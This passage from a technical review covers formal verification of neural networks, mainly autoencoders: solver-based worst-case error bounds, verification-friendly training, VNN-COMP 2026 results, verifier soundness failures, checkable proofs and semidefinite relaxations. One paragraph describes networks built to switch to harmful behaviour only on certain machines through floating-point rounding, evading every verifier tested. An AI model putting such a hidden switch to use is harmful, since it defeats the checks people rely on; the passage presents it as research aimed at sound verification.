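On the first third of the long sine wave, the solver estimated the worst error at 0.422, while the worst random sample had an error of 0.255. On the other three sine windows, the solver's estimates ranged from 0.266 to 0.297 and the sampling estimates from 0.189 to 0.214. The solver's results show that the network is clearly worse on the first third, whereas sampling alone would have suggested that it handles all four windows about equally well. Böing and colleagues also observe that the reconstruction of the worst input is less smooth in that window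 than in the others.

The heartbeat results were as follows.

| Window | Class 1, solver | Class 1, sampling | Class 2, solver | Class 2, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.359 | 1.189 | 1.453 | 1.255 |
| 2 | 1.016 | 0.829 | 0.766 | 0.563 |
| 3 | 0.828 | 0.651 | 0.766 | 0.546 |
| 4 | 1.078 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.774 |

The solver's figures are accurate to within 0.025. For class 2 in the first window, for example, the worst-case error lies between 1.428 and 1.478. Across all 12 regions, the largest error found by sampling was only 60 to 87% of the solver's value. Böing reports that running the sampling longer did not raise the maximum error it found for the sine windows.

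Böing found that the worst inputs usually lie at a corner of the box, and suggests that the error grows with distance from the training data. But geometry alone would put the worst inputs near the corners. The largest error on an affine piece occurs at a corner of that piece, where at least 35 flat boundaries meet. The five ReLU neurons supply at most five of these boundaries, so at least 30 of the 35 readings must be at an end of their allowed range. Uniform sampling almost never produces an input close to such a point, since the chance that 30 particular readings all fall within the outermost tenth of their range is 1 in 10³⁰.

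Unlike sampling, PGD moves readings towards the ends of their ranges at every step, so it would probably have come much closer to the solver's values. Böing and colleagues did not compare the solver with any gradient attack. Böing later used PGD to generate extra training inputs, and training on them substantially reduced the worst-case error on every dataset, but that experiment does not measure how close PGD comes to the worst case. The published comparison therefore shows that random sampling is a weak search, but not whether the solver finds worse inputs than a good gradient attack would.

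### What the boxes cover

The sine boxes leave out most of the training windows, although Böing and colleagues write that the boxes contain the majority of the training data by construction. Their statement is true of individual readings, whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the guarantee applies to a window only if all 35 of its readings are inside the box. Even if "width 0.2" means 0.2 to each side of the curve, a single reading is inside with a probability of about 0.954 and all 35 are inside with a probability of about 0.2, so roughly four out of five training windows are outside. To include half of them, the box would have to reach a little over 0.23 to each side.

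For the heartbeat data, a perfect denoiser that returned the class mean for every input in the box would have a worst-case error of 0.25, the lowest possible for any autoencoder whose code is shorter than its input. The worst-case errors the solver found are three to six times as high. Böing and colleagues nevertheless judge from plots of the worst inputs that the autoencoder seems to denoise all the heartbeat windows very well.

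A reconstruction can look smooth and still be far from the right curve. In the first window of class 2, every input in the box is within 0.25 of the class mean at every reading. For the worst input, the output differs from the input by at least 1.428 at some reading, so it is at least 1.178 from the mean there, almost five times as far as any input in the box can be.

A single number for the whole box also doesn't show where the large errors occur. Böing describes follow-up work that reverses the error condition in the formula, so the solver searches for an input with an error below ε. This bounds the smallest error in a region, which is also useful for anomaly detection. With bounds on both the largest and the smallest error, the user can split the region, then repeatedly split whichever part has the largest gap between the two. This produces a map of the reconstruction error with a proof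 for every part, but it may take many solver runs.

### Do the two classes of heartbeat keep separate codes?

Using the latent codes for a later task, such as classification, requires inputs from different classes to have different codes. Böing and colleagues tested this for the two heartbeat classes by bounding the output at every reading, for all inputs in each class's box. The bounds form a corridor for each class that contains every possible reconstruction of the inputs in its box. In the first three windows, the two corridors overlap too much for a guarantee. In the last window they separate, and the 2021 paper gives reading 137 as an example. Böing and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder keeps the two classes apart in the latent space.

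A worst-case error can supply such corridors, but they are wide. If no error exceeds W, each output is within 0.25 + W of the class mean. For the last window, the upper bounds on W for the two classes are 1.103 and 0.978, so the corridors are guaranteed to separate only at readings where the class means differ by more than about 2.58. Querying the solver about the output itself gives narrower corridors. This query replaces the error part with the condition that a given output reading is above or below some value.

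The bounds on outputs justify a conclusion about codes because two inputs with the same code have the same output. If all outputs for one class are below a certain value at reading 137 and all outputs for the other class are above it, no input from one box can share a code with an input from the other.

This network's decoder is a single linear layer, so the output at reading 137 is a weighted sum of the five numbers in the code, plus a constant. Comparing this sum with a threshold between the two corridors gives a linear classifier that is correct for every input in both boxes. With a deeper decoder, the two sets of codes would still be separate, but the boundary between them might be curved.

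The guarantee covers only inputs near two average heartbeats, not every heartbeat in the two classes, and it applies only to the code of the last window. A system that stores all four codes can use the fourth to distinguish the boxes, but one that must decide after the first 35 readings has no guarantee.

The correct verdict for the first three windows is "unknown". Böing and colleagues write that the clusters mix up there, but overlapping corridors do not prove this. Suppose there were only two readings, and the outputs were (t, t) for one class and (t, t + 1) for the other, with t between 0 and 3. The ranges overlap at both readings, yet the classes never share an output, because the second reading minus the first is always 0 for one class and 1 for the other.

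The solver could check whether an input from the first class's box and an input from the second class's box can have the same code. The formula would contain two copies of the encoder, one for each input, and require their codes to be equal. A solution would be a pair of inputs that the decoder must reconstruct identically. A proof that no solution exists would show that the codes never coincide.

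Böing and colleagues say that checking the latent space directly is impossible because they cannot control where the autoencoder maps the two regions. The two-copy formula does not need that control because it compares the codes wherever they are. Instead of requiring the codes to be equal, the formula could allow them to differ by up to some η in every coordinate. If that formula has no solution, the codes of the two classes always differ by more than η in at least one coordinate. This would matter to a user who rounds the codes to save space, because rounding could otherwise make slightly different codes identical.

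The two encoders together have ten ReLU neurons, which allow at most 1,024 combinations of active and inactive neurons. Each additional neuron can double that number. Böing and colleagues report that their approach with Z3 cannot yet handle even the small images of handwritten digits in MNIST.

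## Making exact checks fast enough to finish

Every ReLU neuron that is active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others gives the solver two cases, so 100 such neurons allow about 10³⁰ combinations. A neuron that stays in one state throughout the region adds no cases, because the solver can replace it with its weighted sum or with zero. The time a check takes therefore depends more on the number of neurons that can switch state within the region than on the size of the network. Training can reduce that number, and a good verifier can settle many combinations at once.

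### Why exact checking is hard in general

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed adversarial input quickly shows whether it works, but deciding whether such an input exists is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Every known method takes exponential time on some cases.

Logic puzzles are a standard example of such problems, and they are easy to turn into networks. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and one rule of the puzzle is "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". A neuron that computes max(0, b − a − c) outputs 1 if the rule is broken and 0 otherwise. The network needs one such neuron per rule, plus two per variable to detect values between 0 and 1. A verifier that can tell whether some input of only 0s and 1s satisfies every rule has solved the puzzle. VNN-COMP, the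 annual competition for neural network verifiers, uses 100 of these networks to look for bugs, because the right answers are known in advance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes them and the other tests.

Trained networks can be much easier to check than the worst case. When Böing counted the affine pieces of two autoencoders, only about 1% of the possible combinations of active and inactive neurons occurred for at least one input. Geometry explains part of this. With two inputs and one layer of ten neurons, each neuron switches between active and inactive along a line in the plane. Ten lines divide the plane into at most 56 parts, so at most 56 of the 1,024 combinations can occur. But each additional neuron can double the work, so seven more neurons can cancel a hundredfold reduction.

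### Training neighbouring pieces to agree

Böing's approach is to train autoencoders that are easier to check. Near a training input x, the autoencoder acts as a single affine map, Ux + B. The k nearest other pieces have their own maps, U₁x + B₁ to U_k x + B_k. Böing adds this penalty to the squared reconstruction error:

λ · (1/k) · Σ (‖U_i − U‖_F + ‖B_i − B‖₂), summed over i = 1 to k.

Here ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when all the neighbouring maps equal the one at x.

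To find the nearest piece, the training program computes the distance from x to the boundary where each neuron switches. Within the current piece, the weighted sum that enters neuron r is a linear function of the input, ⟨V_r, x⟩ + a_r. The neuron switches where this is zero, at a distance of

|⟨V_r, x⟩ + a_r| / ‖V_r‖₂,

and the smallest of these distances belongs to the nearest boundary.

Crossing a boundary normally switches one neuron. Let w be the effect of that neuron's output on the reconstruction. Switching the neuron changes the map by w times the linear function above, so its term in the penalty is ‖w‖ · (‖V_r‖ + |a_r|). Training can reduce this term by weakening either the neuron's influence on the output or the input's influence on the neuron. The penalty most strongly affects the neurons with boundaries closest to the data, which a solver would otherwise have to split on. If w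 reaches zero, the proof no longer depends on the neuron's state.

In an illustration with two inputs, Böing sampled 3,000 points and found 430 pieces without the penalty and 110 with it. The main speed test used sine-wave autoencoders with 100 to 200 ReLU neurons. Böing trained ten networks for each setting and checked each ten times. The penalty made stability checks up to 21 times faster on average, and worst-case error checks up to 16 times faster. Runtimes varied widely, which Böing attributed to the solver because repeated checks of a single network varied as much as checks of different networks.

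Böing then compared seven training methods on five real time-series datasets. The autoencoders had 65 to 84 inputs and hidden layers of 25, 5 and 25 ReLU neurons, and each check had a limit of 300 seconds. Only with the affine-piece penalty did every check finish. The penalty also roughly doubled the radius within which the networks were provably stable, and in most cases its worst-case errors were among the lowest. Classifiers that used the latent codes did about equally well with all seven methods, so the simpler networks had kept the information needed to tell the classes apart.

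Some common training methods made checking harder. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, produced by far the most pieces near the reference inputs and the longest runtimes, and many checks of networks trained with it ran out of time. A method that pushes piece boundaries away from the training data reduced neither the number of pieces nor the runtime. Penalising large weights made them so small that the solver had numerical problems.

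### What the proofs established

Böing's stability proof for the sine data, with ε = 0.288 and δ = 0.1, guarantees denoising only for large disturbances. An input that starts 0.05 from the curve could still end up 0.1 away, and ruling that out would require another proof with a smaller δ.

None of the networks for the five real datasets passed the same test. With δ fixed at 0.1, the largest radius ε for which stability held was always below 0.1. Because the method is exact, a disturbance just larger than ε can move some input's reconstruction by at least 0.1, which is further than the input itself moved. These autoencoders therefore amplify some small disturbances, and a better verifier would not change that result. Böing suggests a larger λ, but warns that it might make the codes less useful for classification.

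An autoencoder also needs a new proof each time it is retrained, even with the same data and settings. Böing trained ten autoencoders at each of several noise levels. More noise in training gave a larger stable radius on average, but the radius varied widely among the ten networks at each level. The radius is a fixed property of a trained network, so these differences must come from randomness in training.

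Böing's follow-up work trained autoencoders on adversarial inputs generated by PGD or by a faster attack that takes a single gradient step. The autoencoders were trained either to reconstruct the adversarial input itself or to recover the original from it. This training lowered the worst-case error and also reduced reconstruction errors in general. Unlike the affine-piece penalty, adversarial training does not simplify the network for the solver.

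### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers now use branch and bound instead of a general logic solver. They usually begin with an attack such as PGD, because finding an adversarial input disproves the property. If the attack fails, the verifier computes a quick upper bound on the error over the whole input region. If the bound is low enough, the property holds. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem in two, either by fixing one neuron as active in one half and inactive in the other or by dividing the region, and repeats the process on each half.

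The two-input autoencoder from the previous section, whose worst error is 3, shows why splitting helps. It has one hidden neuron, h = max(0, x₁ − x₂), its outputs are 2h and −2h, and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Suppose we want to prove that no error exceeds 3.5. The simplest method bounds h and x₁ separately. Since h is at most 2 and x₁ is at least −1, the first output exceeds x₁ by at most 4 + 1 = 5. That bound is too high because it combines h = 2, which requires x₁ = 1, with x₁ = −1. Splitting on the neuron gives two cases. If it is inactive, both outputs are zero and no error exceeds 1. If it is active, both errors are linear functions of the inputs that never exceed 3. Both cases stay below 3.5, which completes the proof.

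In a larger network, the bounds tighten as the verifier fixes more neurons. Once it has fixed them all, each remaining problem is linear and can be solved exactly, so branch and bound is complete. The verifier rarely has to fix every neuron. If a bound succeeds while 80 neurons are still undecided, it settles up to 2⁸⁰ combinations at once.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, save time by fixing several neurons at once and searching for the point at which the proof first succeeds. They can do this because the bounds usually improve with each split. On 500 image-classification problems, their method reduced average runtime by 17 to 30% compared with existing tools.

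### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The table shows its results on six of the 24 benchmarks, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
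| cGAN (image generation) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CORA (image classification) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ViT (image classification) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 (image classification) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier solved every problem on VGG-16, the largest network, but some of those problems allowed only one pixel to change. It left more than a third of the ViT problems unsolved, although those networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters. The ViT networks are transformers, whose layers are harder to bound than ReLU layers, and the benchmark's designers had removed problems that a simple method could solve.

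The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLU neurons each, more than Böing's largest autoencoder. Checks on them originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. But the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which makes it practical to split the input region into smaller pieces. The CORA networks more closely resemble an image autoencoder, with seven layers of 250 ReLU neurons and at least 784 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 84% of those problems.

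SuperSimple is a minimal tool that runs PGD and then tries to prove a bound without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Proving that a property holds usually takes much more effort than showing that it fails, which a simple attack can often do.

Three of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contain a network that works much like a decoder, but none of the benchmarks checks reconstruction error. In cGAN, a generator turns five numbers into a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the request. In the other two, a generator feeds a controller for a taxiing aircraft or a classifier of handwritten digits. Each proof concerns the second network's output, so it does not bound the error in the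 image.

The competition's old file format was one obstacle to testing autoencoders, because it could not directly express a comparison between a network's output and its input. The aircraft benchmark works around this with an added connection that copies the input to the output, which would also work for reconstruction error. A new format, VNN-LIB 2.0, supports such comparisons directly, as well as properties that involve several networks. It should also allow the previous section's query, which uses two copies of an encoder to check whether two classes of heartbeat can share a code. Current tools can probably verify autoencoders as small as Böing's, but the competition has not tested this.

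### When a verifier is wrong

A user can check a counterexample directly, but most verifiers give no evidence when they report that a property holds. The user then has to trust the program, and Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer note in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that such programs often exceed 20,000 lines of code.

Verifiers have made serious errors. In the 2023 competition, a tool called Marabou reported proving every property in the ViT benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the organisers later found these results unsound because of problems with an external solver. No tool had found a counterexample in that benchmark, so comparing the tools' answers could not expose the error.

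The same benchmark produced a similar result in 2026, when a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties and the next best tool reported 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the organisers cannot confirm them. They accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed every problem for which a strong PGD attack found one. On two other benchmarks, the organisers penalised ACT for ten answers.

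Zhou and colleagues built a test for such errors by training networks with hidden counterexamples. They trained each network both to misclassify a chosen input and to resist attacks everywhere else, so that PGD would find no counterexamples nearby. The 26 networks contain 206 known counterexamples and exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

A gradient search can miss many counterexamples. In a version of this test in the 2026 competition, SuperSimple's PGD found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. These networks were trained to defeat PGD, so the result does not show how often PGD misses bad inputs in ordinary autoencoders.

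### Proofs that others can check

A verifier can record its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check, so the verifier itself doesn't have to be trusted. For linear problems, the record is a list of multipliers. In the two-input example, suppose the neuron is active and the first error, x₁ − 2x₂, is above 3.5. The region requires x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1. Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 3, which contradicts the assumption. The multipliers 1 and 2 are the whole certificate for this case, and checking them takes one addition. A complete proof contains such a list for every case at the end of the search, and the checker also confirms that each split covered both states of the neuron.

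If the multipliers are exact fractions, rounding in the solver does not matter. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check one list of multipliers grows linearly with the size of the problem. The bottleneck is the number of lists, since the search may split exponentially many times. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues reduce the size of proofs in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) by removing facts that the verifier derived but did not need. Their best method made proofs 37 to 82% smaller and checking 30 to 88% faster, but added 7 to 20% to the verifier's runtime.

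The checker must also be correct. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors of its own. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) rewrote the checker in a language that also lets them prove it correct. *PICID* (2025) instead translates Marabou's proofs into standard formats used for other logic solvers.

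If a verifier produces a proof that others can check, it no longer matters who wrote the verifier. This now matters in practice because developers created vibecheck, the runner-up at VNN-COMP 2026, in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems without a penalty, while the organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, which received one penalty. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, but its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

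### The network that actually runs

Even a perfect proof usually assumes that the network computes in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents a search for inputs on which rounding makes a network violate properties that a complete verifier has certified.

Szász and colleagues go further and build networks that behave differently depending on the computer. In standard double precision, when results round down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Because the result depends on the order of operations, a network that contains such a sum can use it to switch to harmful behaviour on some machines only. None of the verifiers they tested caught this. Verifying with exact fractions does not help, because the network does have the property being checked when it is computed exactly.

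For someone who trained their own small autoencoder, ordinary rounding is a more likely problem than a hidden switch. With a few hundred neurons and moderate weights, rounding typically changes the output by far less than 0.001. If the proved upper bound is 1.478 and the user can tolerate 1.5, the margin of 0.022 should be enough to cover rounding, though this is an estimate, not a proof. Someone who downloads a network from a stranger cannot assume its weights are harmless.

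Rounding also affects the competition's scoring. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits, so one tool could be marked correct for proving a property and another for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the region. If it meets the output condition only to within 0.0001 on the reference computer, the organisers do not penalise the tool, but they do not use the counterexample to overturn another tool's proof.

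Fixed-point arithmetic stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit, so additions that stay within range give the same result in any order. Szász and colleagues point out that its rounding errors can be bounded, which would allow a proof to cover the network that actually runs.

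## Bounding the decoder of an image model by convex relaxation

Even a small image decoder has thousands of ReLU neurons, far more than the 200 in Böing's largest autoencoder. At that size, a verifier can solve a relaxation, an easier problem whose answer safely overestimates what the network can do. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) does this for the decoder of a VAE that reconstructs MNIST digits. The VAE was not trained to be easy to verify, and the relaxations that need the least computation usually prove very little about such networks.

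### Pushing a box through the network

The cheapest relaxation, interval bound propagation, tracks only the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. If the inputs to a layer lie in a box with centre μ and radius r, the layer's weighted sums lie in a box with

centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r.

Here W holds the weights, b holds the constants, and |W| is W with its minus signs removed. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each interval gives the box for the next layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) report in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that the method takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

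A two-neuron layer from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, shows how the bounds become loose:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, each weighted sum lies between −2 and 2, and each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. If the next layer adds the two neurons, the interval bound on the sum is 4. The true maximum is 2. The neurons can't both reach 2 at once, because z₁ does so only when x₂ is 1 and z₂ only when x₂ is −1. The interval bound is loose because it treats the neurons as independent, although both depend on x₂.

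The excess grows with every layer. Without the ReLUs, applying these weights twice gives 2x₁ and 2x₂, which never exceed 2, but the interval bound is 4. After ten such layers, the true maximum is 32 and the interval bound is 1,024. Some researchers therefore train networks so that their intervals stay tight.

A linear relaxation does somewhat better because it ties each neuron to its own weighted sum. For a weighted sum s between −2 and 2, the ReLU of s is never above the line s/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This is still too high because the relaxation bounds each neuron separately.

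### Writing the network as quadratic constraints

The semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues considers the neurons jointly. It starts by replacing z = max(0, s) with three conditions that mean exactly the same:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z(z − s) = 0.

The product forces z to be either 0 or s, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. The constraints on the input range are also quadratic: x₁² ≤ 1 and x₂² ≤ 1.

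The next step gives each constraint a multiplier and adds the results to the quantity we want to bound. In the example, we can choose 1 for each ReLU product, 1 for x₁² ≤ 1 and ½ for x₂² ≤ 1, and leave out the other constraints. The new expression is

z₁ + z₂ − z₁(z₁ − x₁ − x₂) − z₂(z₂ − x₁ + x₂) + (1 − x₁²) + ½(1 − x₂²).

Whenever the network runs on an allowed input, the two ReLU products are zero and the last two terms are at least zero. The expression is therefore never smaller than z₁ + z₂, and any upper bound on it also holds for z₁ + z₂. Multiplying out shows that it equals

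2.5 − (x₁ − ½(z₁ + z₂))² − ½(x₂ − z₁ + z₂)² − ¼(z₁ + z₂ − 2)².

Squares are never negative, so z₁ + z₂ is at most 2.5. Anyone can check this proof with school algebra, regardless of how the multipliers were found.

The bound depends on the multipliers. An expression like this has a finite maximum only if it does not curve upwards in any direction, that is, if the matrix of its quadratic coefficients is semidefinite. Semidefinite programming searches for the multipliers that meet this condition and give the lowest bound.

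The lowest bound the relaxation can give in this example is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which is above the true maximum of 2. The relaxation requires each ReLU product to be zero only on average over a mixture of cases. Suppose x₁ is always 1, and x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. When x₂ is 1, the real network outputs 2 and 0, but the relaxation permits 1.71 and 0.71, provided the two values swap when x₂ is −1. Neither case could occur in the real network, but the products average to zero across the two cases, and the outputs sum to 1 + √2 in both.

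The advantage of semidefinite over linear relaxation grows with layer size. For a layer with d inputs, d neurons and random weights of 1 or −1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the linear bound on the sum of the neurons grows at least like d², while the semidefinite bound grows like d to the power 1.5.

### Reducing the memory from n⁴ to n

A standard semidefinite solver stores the products of all pairs of neurons in a table. For n neurons, the table has about n² entries, and each step of the solver relates every entry to every other, which takes memory of order n⁴. Dathathri and colleagues estimate this at about 10 petabytes for 10,000 neurons.

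Their solver improves the multipliers by small gradient steps instead, so it doesn't need the n⁴ numbers. Each step requires the direction in which the expression curves upwards most. The Lanczos method finds that direction by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the n × n matrix of coefficients. Forward and backward passes through the network can compute each product, so the solver doesn't have to store the matrix either. It stores only a modest number of vectors of length n, which comes to about 2 million numbers for 200 Lanczos steps and 10,000 neurons.

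The solver can stop at any time and return a valid upper bound. If the current multipliers leave some upward curvature, the solver cancels it by raising the multipliers on each neuron's known range. This loosens the bound but keeps it valid, and further steps usually tighten it again.

That correction needs an accurate value for the curvature. With every neuron rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, underestimating the curvature by 0.001 in a network of 10,000 neurons makes the bound about 5 too low. Lanczos gives only an estimate, so Dathathri and colleagues compute the final bound with a standard eigenvalue routine. This takes 2 hours for the VAE, while Lanczos takes 0.2 seconds. The routine also needs the whole matrix, which has about 100 million entries and takes up 0.8 gigabytes, so the saving to order n applies only to the search for multipliers. The routine works in floating-point arithmetic,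 so the certificate is subject to rounding errors, unlike Z3's proofs.

### How far the decoder's output can drift

Let s be a digit, g the decoder, and μ and σ the centres and standard deviations that the encoder outputs for s. The property that Dathathri and colleagues checked is

‖s − g(z)‖² ≤ 40.97 for every code z with |z_i − μ_i| ≤ ασ_i in each coordinate i.

The reference image is the original digit, the region is a box of codes around the digit's code, and α sets the size of the box. Böing's solver could not handle squared L2 error, but this method treats it as one more quadratic expression.

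The threshold is the median squared distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of a different class. It corresponds to an error of about 0.23 at each of the 784 pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

The decoder has a fully connected layer with 1,568 outputs, followed by two transposed convolutions, which build the image from small patches. It has about 10,000 activations in total. Each check took less than 7 hours on one P100 graphics processor, so checking 100 digits at a single value of α could take up to 29 days on that processor.

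Dathathri and colleagues compared the share of 100 digits that each method could verify as α grew. Interval bounds verified half of the digits at an α of roughly 0.01, and the semidefinite method verified half at roughly 0.5, a box 50 times as wide. On this property, interval bounds lose accuracy both inside the decoder and when they add up the worst error at each pixel as if all the worst errors could occur in one image.

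The PGD attack gives an upper bound on the share of digits that can be verified, because no sound method can verify a digit for which the attack has found an error above the threshold. Up to an α of about 0.1, the share that the semidefinite method verified was close to the share that survived the attack, so together they nearly determine the true share. This close match is reported only up to 0.1, so a digit without a proof at 0.5 may have a code in its box that gives an error above the threshold, or it may be undecided.

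The attack alone would have left more doubt, because an attack can miss a change that fools the network. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight that a small network still classified correctly after PGD ran for 200 steps from each of 10 starting points. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

Running the solver for longer may not close the remaining gap between the bound and the value the attack reached. Dathathri and colleagues compared their solver with a standard one that finds the best multipliers, using ten problems with a small digit classifier. The best semidefinite bound was on average 0.80 above the attack's value, and their solver added only 0.10 to that gap by stopping short of the best multipliers. Better starting ranges for the neurons helped more, raising the share of images verified on that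 classifier from 83.0% to 91.2%. Given the attack's results, at most 93.4% could have been verified. The bounds were looser on larger classifiers.

### What the decoder proof leaves out

The proof begins with a box of codes, so it does not cover the encoder. A small change to a digit might move its code far outside the box, which is what the latent attacks of Tabacof and colleagues are designed to do. A guarantee for the whole autoencoder would also need a proof that the encoder maps every image near s to a code inside the box.

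The box also leaves out nearly all the codes that the VAE would draw at random. The encoder's last layer has 16 outputs, enough for a centre and a standard deviation for each of 8 numbers. With 8 numbers, only about 1 draw in 2,200 falls within half a standard deviation of the centre in every coordinate. To contain 95% of draws, the box would need an α of about 2.7. The certificate is more useful to someone who always decodes from the centre and wants to know how much a small disturbance of the code can affect the reconstruction. For example, rounding each number in the code to the nearest multiple of its standard deviation moves it by at most half a standard deviation, so a proof at α = 0.5 would cover the rounding error.

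The threshold is also loose. Because it is a median, about half of all MNIST digits have a digit of another class within that distance. For those digits, a decoded image could pass the test and still show the wrong number.

### Larger sets of codes

A convex relaxation can include images that the decoder never produces, and this matters more as the set of codes grows. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a convex set that contains two images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) gives the example of a face and its mirror image. The decoder can turn the head smoothly from one to the other, but the average of the two pictures is a meaningless double exposure. A proof by convex relaxation that a classifier gives the same answer at every angle must also cover the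 double exposure, and may fail because of it.

Including the averages at the output doesn't loosen an upper bound on the distance to a reference image s, because if two images are both within the threshold of s, so is their average. Including them is again a problem when the output must stay far from something, since the average of two images far from it may be close to it.

Mirman and colleagues avoid the problem by checking a line of codes instead of a box. A ReLU network turns the line into a chain of straight segments, bending it only where a neuron switches, and this chain can be computed exactly. Because the chain can become very long, their method encloses groups of short, neighbouring segments in boxes and keeps the rest exact. The method scaled to networks with nearly 100,000 neurons. It can also prove bounds on the fraction of the line for which a property holds, which is useful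 when a few codes fail. However, the guarantee doesn't cover codes just beside the line.

In continuing work on wider regions, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that full semidefinite methods still take too much computation above about 10,000 neurons, roughly the size of the 2020 decoder. They build a form of the relaxation that needs less computation into the layer-by-layer bounding that leading verifiers use. To avoid the slow eigenvalue calculation, they use a matrix's largest row sum of absolute values as an upper bound on its eigenvalues. A graphics processor can compute these sums quickly.

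On one CIFAR-10 classifier that had not been trained for easy verification, the new method with branch and bound verified 49% of images, in an average of 49 seconds each. The best earlier tool in the comparison verified 13.5%, and PGD attacks gave an upper limit of 63.5% on the share that could be verified. The regions were L2 balls, which suit random codes better than boxes do. For a code of 8 numbers, a ball that contains 95% of the draws has a radius of 3.9 standard deviations, while a box that contains 95% has corners 7.7 standard deviations from its center. Chiu and colleagues name changes to latent codes as one motive, but they tested only classifiers. Their method bounds linear functions of the output, so applying it to squared reconstruction error would take an extra step.

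### Removing a spike from a signal

A verifier can compute the set of all possible outputs, called the reachable set, for smaller autoencoders. *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool* does this for a five-layer autoencoder that cleans a sensor signal of 100 readings before it reaches a controller. The fault is a single short spike, like one a voltage surge might cause.

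The tool describes a set of signals as a star set, which is a central signal plus multiples of other signals, with linear constraints on the multiples. *NNV* (2020), the paper on the tool, favours star sets because they pass easily through a network's linear steps, which transform the signals and leave the constraints unchanged. In the two-neuron example, a star set would record that both weighted sums depend on the same x₂. If a neuron can switch, the exact version of the method splits the set in two, one part for each state, which would give the true maximum of 2 in the example. The number of parts can grow as fast as the number of cases in a logic solver. But if only the reading with the spike varies, the input set is a line, and each neuron in the first layer can split it only once.

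Pal and Johnson propose two measures. Percentage robustness is the share of time steps at which the reachable outputs stay within a permitted distance of the fault-free signal. The un-robustness grade is the largest deviation from that signal divided by the permitted distance, so a grade above 1 is a failure.

The reported results are for one example signal. With a permitted distance of 0.0389, the outputs stayed within the limits throughout. With 0.0233, they did so at 95 of the 100 time steps, a robustness of 95%, and the grade was 1.55. This percentage is the share of time steps within the limits, not the probability that the controller is safe, since a single reading outside its range might cause a malfunction.

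The grade is calculated from the deviation between 0.7057 and 0.6695, but 0.7057 is wrongly labelled as the lower permitted limit. If it were that limit, the signal would be at 0.7290 and the output would be 0.0595 away from it, which would exceed the wider limit too. The figures agree only if 0.7057 is the signal's own value, and in that case the grade of 1.55 is correct.

In 2020, Mirman et al. and Dathathri et al. verified decoders, and Böing et al. verified complete autoencoders. These three papers predate the NNV study, which describes itself as the first formal verification of autoencoders.

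NNV has since gained a statistical method for networks too large for it to compute reachable sets, but this method gives only probabilistic guarantees. NNV came fifth of seven tools in the 2025 verification competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

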